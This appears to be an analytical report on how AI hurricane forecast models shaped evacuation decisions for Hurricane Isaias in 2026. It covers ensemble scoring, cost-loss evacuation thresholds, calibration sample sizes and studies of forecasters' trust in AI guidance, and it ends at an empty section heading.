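
Isaias is the closest thing so far to a test of AI guidance in an American hurricane evacuation. It formed in the southern Gulf and made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on the evening of Friday 9 October.

The physics-based and AI forecasts differed from the start. According to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, the physics-based models forecast a weaker, slower storm that would strike Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, while the AI models pointed to a stronger, faster one heading for coastal Alabama or the Panhandle. The physics-based ensembles of the European Centre and the US weather service put landfall at least 24 hours too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, Google's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours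 and came closest to the correct location.

The official forecast moved towards the AI models before officials ordered evacuations. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the Center shifted its track east on Wednesday morning, though not as far east as Google's mean, and issued the first coastal watches. Warnings followed that night. Okaloosa County, which includes Destin, had declared an emergency at 5 pm, according to the Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026).

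At 4 am on Thursday, the forecaster Philippe Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) that the physics-based models put the storm farther west than the AI models did. He relied on Google's ensemble mean and HCCA, which he called the Center's best track guidance of the year. The forecast put Isaias offshore with 90-knot winds at 1 pm on Friday and inland by 1 am on Saturday. A hurricane warning covered roughly 200 miles of coast, from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to the eastern edge of Bay County in Florida.

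The evacuation orders came later that day:

- Santa Rosa County ordered people out of Zones A and B, low-lying areas and mobile homes from 12:30 pm, as Hasenberg (2026), in *Navarre Beach given evacuation order*, reported.
- Escambia County, around Pensacola, gave an order covering the same kinds of places, and opened shelters at 3 pm. The local news site's *Evacuation Order Issued For Escambia Zones A&B, All Mobile Homes, Low-Lying Areas* (2026) notes that the zones reach well inland along the rivers.
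- By the afternoon, orders were in place in seven Florida counties, according to Wood (2026), in *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties*. ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) lists them as Escambia, Santa Rosa, Okaloosa, Walton, Bay, Gulf and Franklin.
- Alabama's governor ordered tourists and other non-residents to leave the coast of Baldwin County and Dauphin Island.

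Isaias made landfall at about 8:30 pm on Friday with winds of 105 mph, 32 hours after Santa Rosa's order took effect. The deadline for evacuating was the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds, which would have come some hours before landfall.

Local reports of the two county orders don't mention a model. The obvious basis for the orders was the official forecast, through which AI guidance shaped the information officials had on Thursday. The Center issued another full forecast at 10 am, before Santa Rosa's order took effect. If officials had planned around the physics-based ensembles instead, they would have expected the winds about a day later. Waiting another day would have moved Santa Rosa's order to midday Friday, eight hours before landfall.

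That is a conjecture, and the orders might have come on Thursday anyway, because so much of the coast was under a warning. The official track was also off, running due north towards the Alabama-Florida border, about 55 nautical miles west of Destin. An error of that size is ordinary for a forecast made about 40 hours ahead, and the orders covered enough of the coast to allow for it.

Google's ensemble was less impressive at predicting storm strength. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros that its intensity forecasts for Isaias were not as good as the official ones (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

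### Ranking the ensembles for Isaias

HurriLab, a weather technology company, ranked the ensembles for Isaias by their fair energy scores, in an analysis that Lowry published. All the current versions of Google's model ranked highest, with nearly equal scores. The AI ensembles of the European Centre and the US weather service came next, and the two physics-based ensembles were far behind.

The fair energy score is the fair CRPS with distances on a map in place of differences between single numbers. It equals the members' average distance from the observed position minus half the average distance between two members, and lower is better. The "fair" version gives an ensemble no advantage merely for having more members, which mattered in 2026, when Google was running ensembles of 64 and of 1,000 members.

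Lowry describes the score as weighing track error and how closely the ensemble members agree. Agreement helps only if the members agree on the right place. Suppose a storm will strike either Destin or a point 200 nautical miles to the west, and three large ensembles forecast it differently.

| Where the members put the storm | Score if it hits Destin | Score if it hits the western point | Average if both are equally likely |
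|---|---|---|---|
| All at Destin | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| All at the western point | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Half at each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the odds really are even, the ensemble that splits its members is the best of the three and will have the best average score over many storms. But on any one storm, an overconfident ensemble that happens to be right will score better. The ranking for Isaias shows that Google's members were close to the actual track, but not whether the ensemble's confidence was justified or whether it gave Destin and Pensacola the right chance of hurricane-force wind.

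HurriLab is also not a fully independent judge. Its founder, Wallace Hogsett, left the Center in 2026 after leading its adoption of AI models. The Center had worked with Google DeepMind to develop the hurricane model, and some Center forecasters co-authored the WeatherNext Cyclones study.

### Few live scores for probabilities

Most published live scores, including every comparison between Google and the official forecast, measure the average error of a single predicted position or wind speed. For an ensemble, that means scoring the mean and ignoring the spread, so Google's mean could be the most accurate track forecast available even if its ensemble were overconfident.

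Mark DeMaria compiled scores for forecasts of rapid intensification in 2025, which Local 10 published. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the storm intensifies rapidly and 0.09 if it doesn't. Google's ensemble gave the best probabilities two to three days ahead but performed poorly at shorter lead times. Google replaced its tracking program in September, which may have affected the result.

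The longer lead times are more useful for a county that needs 36 hours or more to move people. But the Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness, so a good score doesn't prove that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

Cangialosi and colleagues published reliability diagrams, which compare forecast probabilities with how often the event happened, for the chance that a cyclone will form. Forecasters set these probabilities by judgement. Over 664 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though cyclones formed somewhat more often than forecast when the stated chance was 70 to 90%. An evacuation official needs the same diagram for the chance of dangerous wind at a particular place. The two seasons had only one American hurricane landfall between them, which is far too few cases to draw that diagram.

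### How forecasters use AI guidance now

At the Center, AI models are one input among several. Forecasters tested them in 2024, began using them in official forecasts during 2025, and by October 2026 were giving Google's mean extra weight when the models disagreed. Hogsett argued that the two kinds of model are useful together because they make different errors, which helps forecasters see the full range of outcomes. Isaias shows the difficulty with that argument, because when the two groups point to different states, a forecaster has to decide whether the gap reflects real uncertainty or an error in one group.

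Brennan told Meszaros that human forecasters provide continuity, because model forecasts can change sharply from one six-hourly update to the next. From 2023 to 2025, the Center's four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts did change less between updates than those of the leading physics-based models and HCCA. Forecasters also use the track to predict hazards such as surge, which Google's model doesn't predict.

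AI guidance has so far had less effect on the official probabilities than on the official track. The Center used its forecast errors from 2021 to 2025 to generate the 1,000 simulated storms behind the 2026 wind-speed probabilities, and AI models contributed to the official forecast only in 2025. If AI models have since made the track forecast more accurate, the simulated storms are now scattered too widely. The stated chance of hurricane-force wind would then be too low for towns near the forecast track and too high for towns far from it, until the older errors drop out of the record.

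Google and NOAA are experimenting with using the 1,000-member AI ensemble as an input to these probabilities, which would make them better reflect the uncertainty of the current storm.

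## Decision analysis: how good a probability must be

Most scores for live forecasts measure the accuracy of a single predicted position or wind speed, but an official has to use a probability to decide whether to order an evacuation. How accurate the probability must be depends on what an evacuation costs and how much harm it prevents.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have analysed such decisions with the cost-loss model since the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives its central rule by comparing two expenses. Protective action costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss of L. If its probability is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, so the official should act when

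p > C / L.

Suppose evacuating a zone costs 1 unit, and a flood with everyone still there costs 10. The threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. At a true risk of 20%, giving the order costs 1 and withholding it costs 2 on average. If the forecast risk is 5%, the official gives no order, and the expected loss is 2 instead of 1. The table compares this error with some others.

| True risk | Stated risk | Order? | Average cost | Average cost of the right decision |
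|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | No | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 60% | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12% | 8% | No | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 15% | Yes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1% | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An error in the stated risk adds no cost if the stated and true risks are on the same side of the threshold. Stating 60% for a 20% risk is a large error, but the official gives the same order. If the two risks are on opposite sides, the extra cost is L times the distance from the true risk to the threshold, so stating 8% for a 12% risk does little harm.

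With a threshold this low, underestimating the probability can add far more to the loss than overestimating it. A needless evacuation wastes at most 1 unit, whereas failing to evacuate before a flood that is certain to happen wastes 9. AI models that make hurricanes too weak underestimate the probability of dangerous winds. In the earlier example of an ensemble with the right tracks but winds of 55 knots instead of 80, a 40% chance of hurricane-force wind became zero. At these costs, the expected loss without an evacuation would be 4 units, instead of 1 with one.

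A single official needs accurate probabilities only around one threshold for acting. But a public forecast goes to hospitals, ports and counties with different thresholds, so it has to be calibrated over most of the range of probabilities.

The rule also covers action that prevents only part of the loss. In Richardson's general version, the threshold is

cost of a needless order / (cost of a needless order + net saving from a justified order).

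In the first example the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If half the loss is damage to buildings, which flood whether or not people have left, a justified order saves only 5 − 1 = 4, so the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

Officials seldom have the figures to fill in this formula. Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, note that there is little evidence on the size of evacuation costs. Some researchers have begun to put a dollar value on the losses. FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026) describes a model in which an injury costs $133,066 on average. For military bases, the model estimates that a skilled forecast saves from about $200,000 to more than $70 million per storm, depending on the size of the base.

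An official can also find a threshold without putting a price on lives. Richardson suggests asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. For example, the official could be asked whether they would rather order an evacuation or accept a 5% chance of a flood in an occupied zone, and then asked again with a 2% chance. The threshold is the probability at which the two options seem equally bad. A risk-averse official will settle on a lower threshold than one calculated from average costs.

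### Relative economic value

Researchers can use the same model to compare forecasts. Relative economic value is the share of the possible saving that a forecast achieves:

value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast).

Without a forecast, an official knows only how often the event happens, and chooses the cheaper of always acting and never acting. Suppose the event happens on 50 of 1,000 occasions, with C = 1 and L = 10. Never acting costs 500 and always acting costs 1,000, so the official never acts. With a perfect forecast, the official would act only on those 50 occasions, at a cost of 50. Now suppose an imperfect forecast leads to 120 orders, which cover 40 of the 50 events. The orders cost 120 and the ten missed events cost 100, for a total of 220. The forecast's value is (500 − 220) / (500 − 50), or 62%, even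 though two-thirds of the orders were unnecessary.

Alet and colleagues calculated this value for the same track and wind probabilities as in their reliability diagrams, three to ten days ahead. WeatherNext Cyclones improved significantly on the European Centre's physics-based ensemble at many lead times. It also did better than GenCast for track probabilities; GenCast does not provide the wind probabilities. The researchers published the results as curves covering cost-loss ratios from 0.1% to 100%, without figures for any particular threshold. The calculation adds up results over grid cells, so it includes strikes on empty ocean as well as on cities.

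For each cost-loss ratio, the researchers tried every probability threshold on the test cases and reported the best value. This is a common convention, but it hides poor calibration. If an ensemble always gave half the true risk, an official whose costs imply a 10% threshold would do best to act when the forecast probability reaches 5%. The published value would assume that choice, so it would match the value of a perfectly calibrated ensemble. But an official who took the forecast at face value and acted at 10% would not order an evacuation until the true risk reached 20%.

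The results therefore show that WeatherNext Cyclones separates dangerous cases from safe ones better than the older ensemble does. Reliability diagrams separately test whether officials can take its stated probabilities literally. Richardson notes that forecasters can usually correct a miscalibrated forecast by relabelling its probabilities. If events given a 5% probability happen 10% of the time, forecasters publish 10% instead, but they need enough past cases to measure the error first.

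Officials with low thresholds also gain the most from large ensembles. In an idealised calculation for an event that happens 1% of the time, Richardson found potential benefits from several hundred members when most users had low cost-loss ratios. For common events, increasing the ensemble beyond about 50 members added little.

The best model can also depend on the threshold. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares the European Centre's physics-based IFS with its AI model, AIFS, for cities exposed to natural hazards. In some southern European cities, the IFS was better where protection was cheap relative to the loss, because it missed fewer events, while AIFS was better where protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. Blurring would tend to produce this pattern, since a model that understates extremes predicts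 fewer of them. An evacuation order with a low threshold resembles the case where the IFS was better.

### Waiting for the next forecast

The simple rule applies to a decision made once, but a county receives a new hurricane forecast every six hours. Regnier and Harr's *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts* replaces the choice between protecting and not protecting with a choice between protecting and waiting. An official should then act only if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting.

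Suppose the risk is 20%, with C = 1 and L = 10 as before. The next forecast has a 40% chance of putting the risk at 50% and a 60% chance of putting it at zero. Ordering an evacuation now costs 1. If there is time to wait, an official can give the order only if the risk rises, which costs 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though the current risk is twice the threshold.

Suppose the clearance time is about to run out, so that an order six hours later would prevent only half the loss. If the risk rises to 50%, the late order costs 1 plus a 50% chance of losing 5, or 3.5. The average cost of waiting is 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4, so the official should order now.

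Both calculations assume that the current probability equals the average of the probabilities that may follow it. *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008) builds the same assumption into its model of when to act, wait or ignore a storm. An AI model that weakens storms more at longer lead times violates this assumption, because the stated risk will tend to rise as the storm approaches. An official may then not see the risk exceed the threshold until it is too late to act.

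The savings from planning around future forecasts seem modest. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) simulated storms based on past tracks. In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, officials who took the value of waiting into account saved up to 8% compared with those who applied the simple rule again at each forecast.

Long clearance times make false alarms unavoidable. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) estimated that if officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms at typical clearance times, and more than 90% in some places. These rates don't imply bad judgement. If an official's threshold for evacuating is a 10% probability of a strike, and a calibrated forecast gives exactly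 10%, evacuating is the right choice even though nine in ten such evacuations will be false alarms.

Regnier also estimated that deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year around major population centres. According to Kim and Bickel, that figure is based on evacuating 460 miles of coast, more than twice the length under a hurricane warning before Isaias.

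Track forecasts have improved much since then. According to Kim and Bickel, the 2007 forecast cone had a radius of 69 nautical miles at 24 hours and 124 at 48 hours. The 48-hour radius in 2026 is 62 nautical miles, so a two-day forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 2007. Regnier's 76% came from a model of storm motion based on past tracks, and it is probably too high for an official using current forecasts.

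In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) used official forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, for some regions that must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction in lead time could cut the false alarm rate by more than 10%. A more accurate forecast should help in a similar way. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google's average track error at 48 hours was about the same as the official error at 36 hours. If that 12-hour advantage lasts, it would be worth about two of Regnier's six-hour reductions, but it comes from one season and describes the ensemble mean, not the probabilities.

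Waiting can also spare a county from reversing an evacuation order. As Hurricane Dorian approached Florida in 2019, one county issued a mandatory order on 1 September, postponed it to 2 September as the storm weakened, and lifted it on 4 September. Peterson, June and colleagues (2020) found in *Evacuation or Shelter in Place in Assisted Living* that seven assisted living communities there evacuated anyway.

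### Deaths on the road and distrust afterwards

Hurricane Rita shows how deadly an evacuation can be. In September 2005, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than three million people fled the Texas coast. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* reports that the state linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of which occurred before the storm reached Texas. A bus fire killed 23 people, and ten died from overheating. The National Weather Service attributes only seven deaths in the United States directly to Rita.

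Those seven deaths are a poor measure of how many people would have died without an evacuation. The surge destroyed coastal communities in southwestern Louisiana, yet the Weather Service's Lake Charles office recorded just one direct death in its area. The office contrasts that with the hundreds who died there in Hurricane Audrey, 48 years earlier, and credits better preparation and response to warnings.

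In the cost-loss rule, deaths during an evacuation belong in C. If evacuating a zone would kill one person on average and save 20 if a flood came, the threshold based on deaths alone is 5%. If traffic jams raised the evacuation toll to four, the threshold would rise to 20%. Many of those who fled Hurricane Rita came from places that were not in serious danger, and they slowed people leaving places that were. Probabilities that distinguish better between neighbouring places could therefore save lives on the roads as well as in the flood zone.

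The threshold also differs between groups. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents After Hurricane Irma* cites research on Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike in which nursing home residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who stayed. But twelve residents who stayed in a home near Miami died after Irma cut the power to its air conditioning. An official may therefore need one threshold for healthy adults and a higher one for frail residents whose building is above the flood level and has backup power.

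False alarms may also do harm if they lead people to ignore later evacuation orders. When Hurricane Ike threatened the Houston area in 2008, tens of thousands of residents refused to leave, many because they remembered the 2005 evacuation for Hurricane Rita. One man whose drive to Dallas had taken 25 hours during Rita stayed home for Ike, and a foot of water entered his house.

Ike also provides evidence against a collapse in trust, because more than 1.5 million people left before it, only three years after the Rita evacuation. That is about half as many as before Rita, but the drop is weak evidence of lost trust, because Rita came just after Katrina and frightened people far from the coast. Those who stayed during Ike may also have been reacting to the traffic during the Rita evacuation more than to the forecast. Neither storm gives a reliable estimate of how much a single false alarm reduces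 later compliance.

Officials can still test how much the answer would matter. If lost trust adds 0.5 to the cost of a needless order in the first example, the threshold rises from 10% to 1.5 / (1.5 + 9), or about 14%. The added cost would have to be much larger to justify not ordering an evacuation at a 20% risk. Missed warnings could also reduce trust, which would lower the threshold.

Low compliance with evacuation orders can be deadly, whatever its cause. *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* reports that about half of the drowning deaths in the 2012 storm happened in flooded homes already under mandatory evacuation orders.

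### From wind to water

American officials draw evacuation zones mainly around storm surge, so they usually need the probability that water will reach a given depth. Wind forecasts affect that probability through a surge model. For each of the National Hurricane Center's simulated storms, the model computes how the wind and low pressure would pile up water against a particular coast, given the depth of the sea and the shape of the shore.

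The force of wind on water rises roughly with the square of the wind speed. If a forecast understates the wind by 20%, the force calculated from it is about 0.8², or 64%, of the real value. How much this lowers the forecast surge varies from coast to coast.

Suppose 15 of 100 simulated storms would bring 8 feet of water to a zone, 5 would bring 12 feet, and the rest would leave it dry. The chance of at least 6 feet is 20%. If every storm's wind is 20% too weak and the surge shrinks in proportion to the wind's force, which varies with the square of its speed, 8 feet becomes about 5 and 12 feet becomes about 8. Only five storms would then bring more than 6 feet, so the stated chance is 5%. A county that orders evacuation at a 10% chance would not order one, although the tracks are right and the wind error looks moderate.

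Averaging the wind before running the surge model causes a similar error. If a town faces equal chances of 100 knots and 20 knots, the mean is 60 and its square is 3,600, but the average of the two squares is 5,200. Forecasters therefore need to run the surge model on each ensemble member and then combine the results.

Peak wind only partly determines the surge. Rita's maximum wind fell from 155 knots over the Gulf to 100 knots at landfall, but the storm grew as it weakened. Knabb, Brown and Rhome (2006), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Rita*, estimate that hurricane-force winds reached up to about 75 nautical miles from the centre the day before landfall. The surge was as high as about 15 feet around Cameron, Louisiana, and water reached Interstate 10, some 25 nautical miles inland. Just west of the landfall point, at Sabine Pass, incomplete gauge records suggest a surge of at least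 5 feet. An AI forecast with the correct peak wind could still give a bad surge probability if it got the storm's size or landfall point wrong.

Official surge forecasts don't use raw AI winds directly, because human forecasters set the intensity first. Cangialosi and colleagues found little bias in the official Atlantic intensity forecasts for 2025 up to 72 hours ahead, but the forecast winds were clearly too low at four and five days. The danger is greater for an agency without such forecasters, which might run a surge model directly on AI weather maps. Its flood probabilities would then be based on winds that are too weak.

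### How many cases a calibration check needs

Suppose a researcher collects 50 independent forecasts that gave a 10% chance of dangerous wind. If the forecasts are calibrated, about five events should follow, but chance alone makes the number vary. The standard error of the observed frequency is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.042,

or about 4 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 10% covers roughly 2% to 18%. Even with perfect calibration, nine or more events (18%) will occur about 6% of the time, so the researcher can't tell a true 10% from a true 18%. The difference would matter to a county that acts at 15%. Having a four-in-five chance of detecting it, with a conventional significance test, takes about 130 independent forecasts. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 900.

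Hurricane forecasts are far from independent. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but for only 13 storms. If a model gets the currents steering a storm wrong, its forecasts for that storm may be wrong for days and for every town along the coast. Suppose the 50 forecasts cover five storms, ten for each, and the outcomes within a storm have a correlation of 0.5. They then contain about as much information as nine independent forecasts (50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The standard error is 10 percentage points, as large as the probability being checked.

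Alet and colleagues allowed for this dependence when they compared models. For track and intensity errors, they resampled whole cyclones instead of individual forecasts. For strike probabilities, they used a method that accounts for correlation over time. These precautions prevent false confidence, but the number of storms still limits the comparison.

On average, five hurricanes affect the US coast every three years, two of them major, according to *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Evacuations on a Coastal Georgia Hospital*. At that rate, a reliability diagram with ten probability bands and just five landfalls in each would need 50 landfalls, or about 30 years of data, which is probably longer than any version of an AI model will stay in service.

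Even a large sample from one season can mislead about calibration. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's seven-day probabilities of cyclone formation in the Atlantic were too low in the 10 to 30% range but looked better calibrated above 30%. When Cangialosi and colleagues combined the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the probabilities were too low in most ranges.

Researchers can get more cases by pooling storms from all oceans, as Alet and colleagues did for their reliability diagrams. This assumes that a stated 10% means the same thing everywhere. The assumption has some support, because WeatherNext Cyclones' advantage over other models in track and intensity did not clearly depend on the ocean or on distance from land. But a model can have a steady advantage in average error without its probabilities being equally well calibrated in each place.

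There are also reasons to expect the oceans to differ. Official track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect, probably because aircraft were collecting more observations. A model's errors may therefore be smaller near the US coast than over the open ocean, and an ensemble with the right spread on average could have too much spread for the storms that prompt American evacuations. Researchers should compare the oceans before pooling their data, although small samples will reveal only large differences.

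Another option is to check forecasts of weaker winds. Many more places get winds of 34 knots than of 64, so a check at the lower threshold gives a firmer answer sooner. It is also useful because the arrival of 34-knot winds sets the deadline for leaving. But hurricane-force winds need their own check, since a model that cuts off the peaks could get the 34-knot area right and still miss the most dangerous winds.

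Tests on past storms could add decades of cases, provided the model did not train on them. Applying the results to future storms assumes that the starting data were as good then as they are now and that past storms resemble future ones. Holding storms back for testing also leaves less data to train an AI model. If Alet and colleagues' yearly retraining of WeatherNext Cyclones were extended back 20 years, the early versions would have trained on far fewer storms than the current one, and their calibration might not match that of the model officials use.

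## Studies of forecasters and emergency managers, and what explanations can add

A calibrated probability helps only if the official who receives it reads it correctly and acts in time. Researchers have studied how emergency managers and the public respond to uncertain forecasts, and have asked weather forecasters what they need before they will rely on an AI model. The forecasters said they needed a good record on past cases and some explanation of why the model works or fails.

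### Evacuation decisions with more and less information

Noah Dormady of Ohio State University led an experiment that closely resembled a real evacuation decision. Arenschield (2021) describes it in *Higher numeracy skills led to better hurricane evacuation decisions by government officials*. The participants were 81 emergency managers and other safety officials, mostly from coastal states, and 227 students. They faced a storm that behaved like Hurricane Rita, without being told so. With each advisory, they decided whether and when to evacuate, and which areas. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive limited information and others to receive much more, including alternative tracks.

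Officials with the most complete forecasts gave their communities 16.6 to 22.8 more hours to leave. People who did well on a test of probability and statistics ordered evacuations about nine hours earlier than those who did badly. That difference is most of the delay in Lee County's evacuation order for parts of Zone C before Hurricane Ian. Less numerate officials also evacuated tens of thousands more people than necessary. Dormady blames a lack of training in probability and risk.

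The experiment varied both how much information people had and whether it included probabilities, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the probabilities. The researchers also judged decisions by what Rita did, and in a single storm a poor decision can turn out well by luck.

The evidence on probabilities is more direct for the public. In a University of Washington experiment summarised by PreventionWeb, false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings, and warnings worked best when they included a probability. The experiment is better evidence of lost trust than the comparison of turnout before Hurricanes Rita and Ike, because the researchers controlled the false alarms. But the participants were deciding whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and a needless evacuation is a much greater burden on a family than needless salting.

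The forecast cone doesn't give probabilities for particular towns, so an official whose evacuation plan calls for action at a 10% chance of flooding can't use it to tell whether that threshold has been met.

### How emergency managers read a probability

The wording of a probability can change an experienced official's answer. Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues (2019) showed this in *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, a survey of 231 county emergency managers in 29 US states. They described a flood threatening a community of 1,000 homes and randomly varied the wording. Some managers read that "1 out of every 10 homes" could suffer severe damage without immediate action, while others read that there was "a 0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged".

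More than 30% of the managers who read the first version called the loss "not at all acceptable", compared with less than 15% of those who read the second. Wernstedt and colleagues treat the two versions as numerically equivalent and attribute the difference to how people process numbers.

The versions can also mean different things. "1 out of every 10 homes" suggests that about 100 homes will suffer damage. A 0.1 probability could mean a 10% chance that the whole community floods and a 90% chance that nothing happens. The average loss is the same, but an official would prepare for the two situations differently. Some managers may therefore have understood the numbers well but interpreted the question differently.

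Only 14% of the managers worked in the South, which has 45% of US counties, so the sample probably included few people with hurricane experience.

Emergency managers already use probabilities in tornado forecasts. Since 2006, tornado watches from the federal Storm Prediction Center have included the chance of two or more tornadoes in the watch area and the chance of at least one strong tornado. Dunham, in *Tornado Watch Probabilities in Practice*, found these probabilities very reliable overall. Many emergency managers do more to prepare as the probability rises.

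Most of the managers knew what the probabilities referred to, but many confused them with those in the Center's longer-range outlooks, which give the chance of a tornado near any given point. A tornado may be likely somewhere in a large watch area even though the chance for each town is small.

Hurricane probabilities can cause the same confusion. In the two-town example, a regional official who took each town's 50% as the region's chance of needing rescue crews would understate that chance by half.

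Few emergency managers seem to reject probabilities outright. More than 230 people responded to a survey by the WxEM Project, which collects regular feedback from emergency managers, and only seven went on to the question for those who don't use probabilities from the National Weather Service. The respondents were willing to give routine feedback on forecasts, so they may be more comfortable with probabilities than their colleagues.

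### The probability at which officials act

American officials have no common probability threshold for ordering an evacuation. NYU Stern's *A Category 5 Decision* describes a 2014 study of evacuation orders, which concluded that the costs of errors determine the threshold, as in the cost-loss rule. Those costs differ from county to county. *High-resolution impact-based early warning system for riverine flooding* notes that decision-makers often have to set their own threshold when agencies define no official one.

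In *Can We Make More Certain Decisions from Less Certainty?*, Boucher (2024) of the National Weather Service says the service can supply the odds that the weather will cross a user's own threshold, provided the user says what it is. One example is a land manager who may light a controlled fire only if gusts stay below 20 mph. Even with a forecast of 17 mph, which appears to allow the fire, the chance of gusts above 20 mph is 27% if errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mph.

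An evacuation plan could use the same approach. Lee County's reported triggers for surge are specific enough for a forecaster to calculate the probabilities at each update. But a written trigger doesn't guarantee action, as the county's late orders before Ian showed.

A probability may also be more useful when it comes with a description of the likely impacts. In *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*, Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues recommend this for graphics that show probabilities.

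### What forecasters need before they trust AI guidance

Emergency managers get most of their hurricane information from forecasters, who decide how much weight to give each model. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) examined how forecasters make that choice. Between October 2021 and May 2022, they surveyed 16 National Weather Service forecasters and interviewed each for about an hour and a half. Each reviewed one of two experimental AI tools, which predicted either thunderstorm type or the chance of large hail up to 36 hours ahead.

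Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information about a forecasting tool. At least half called these essential, both for learning a tool and for using it on shift:

- how well its forecasts had matched reality, and how that compared with other guidance
- its failure modes, the situations in which it tends to go wrong
- its input variables, and a way to see which inputs led to a given output
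- a way to interact with it and to compare it with observations.

For training, all 16 considered it essential or useful to know why a tool works or fails, and most considered it essential to examine its predictions for past cases.

During the interview, the forecasters read more about the tool and said whether each piece of information changed their trust in it. The published counts for training data cover 14 of the 16 forecasters, and some information applied to only one of the tools.

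| Information | Raised trust | Made no difference | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record on past forecasts | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training data | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm-type tool) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail tool) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Results with a physics-based model it had not trained on (storm-type tool) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

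On a scale from 0 to 10, the forecasters' trust ranged from 2 to 8 before they read the details and from 3.5 to 9 afterwards. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted to use the tool themselves before trusting it further. Cains and colleagues concluded that trust develops over time, through training, studying past cases and using the tool on real weather.

Nearly everything the forecasters read tended to raise their trust. The study did not include a deliberately poor tool, so it can't show whether this information helps forecasters tell a good model from a bad one. This gap matters because an explanation that makes every model seem more trustworthy would do harm.

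The forecasters disagreed about how well they had to understand a model's workings. One said, "I don't trust black boxes." Another would use a model straight away if it performed well, without knowing how it produced its output. Even those who wanted detailed explanations didn't necessarily want them during a storm. One asked for them in training before the season, and others said fast-moving events leave no time to study a tool's inner workings.

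Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, combined these interviews with 13 others about coastal fog. The researchers told 17 of the 29 forecasters at the start that the tool used AI, and this did not harm their opinion of it. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern (2025), who directs the research institute behind both studies, lists the forecasters' main concerns, including that models would miss extreme events because their training data contained too few of them. The experiment that removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data supports that concern.

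Korean forecasters made similar requests. The developers of a short-range rainfall system held 16 online meetings with a national weather research institute and three with outside experts. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reports that users wanted to know how well the model performed for each type of rainfall, why it produced its output, and how reliable the prediction was for a particular place. The first and last questions concern past errors and uncertainty, so a developer can answer them without explaining the network.

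### Forecasters and blurred maps

McGovern also reports that in spring 2024, forecasters and researchers at a federal testbed compared week-ahead forecasts from three global AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2) with those from the physics-based GFS. They rated the GFS highest on average and chose it as the best model on 11 of 20 days. They chose GraphCast on four days, and its average rating was statistically similar to the GFS's.

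The participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored best on objective measures. McGovern suggests that they probably liked its more realistic detail. If so, blurring lowers forecasters' trust in an AI model even when its average error is low. But forecasters may also trust a sharp map too much, since week-ahead detail is often in the wrong place. The comparison also favoured the GFS, because the participants judged all the forecasts against the GFS's own later analysis of the weather.

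### Emergency managers and AI in 2025 and 2026

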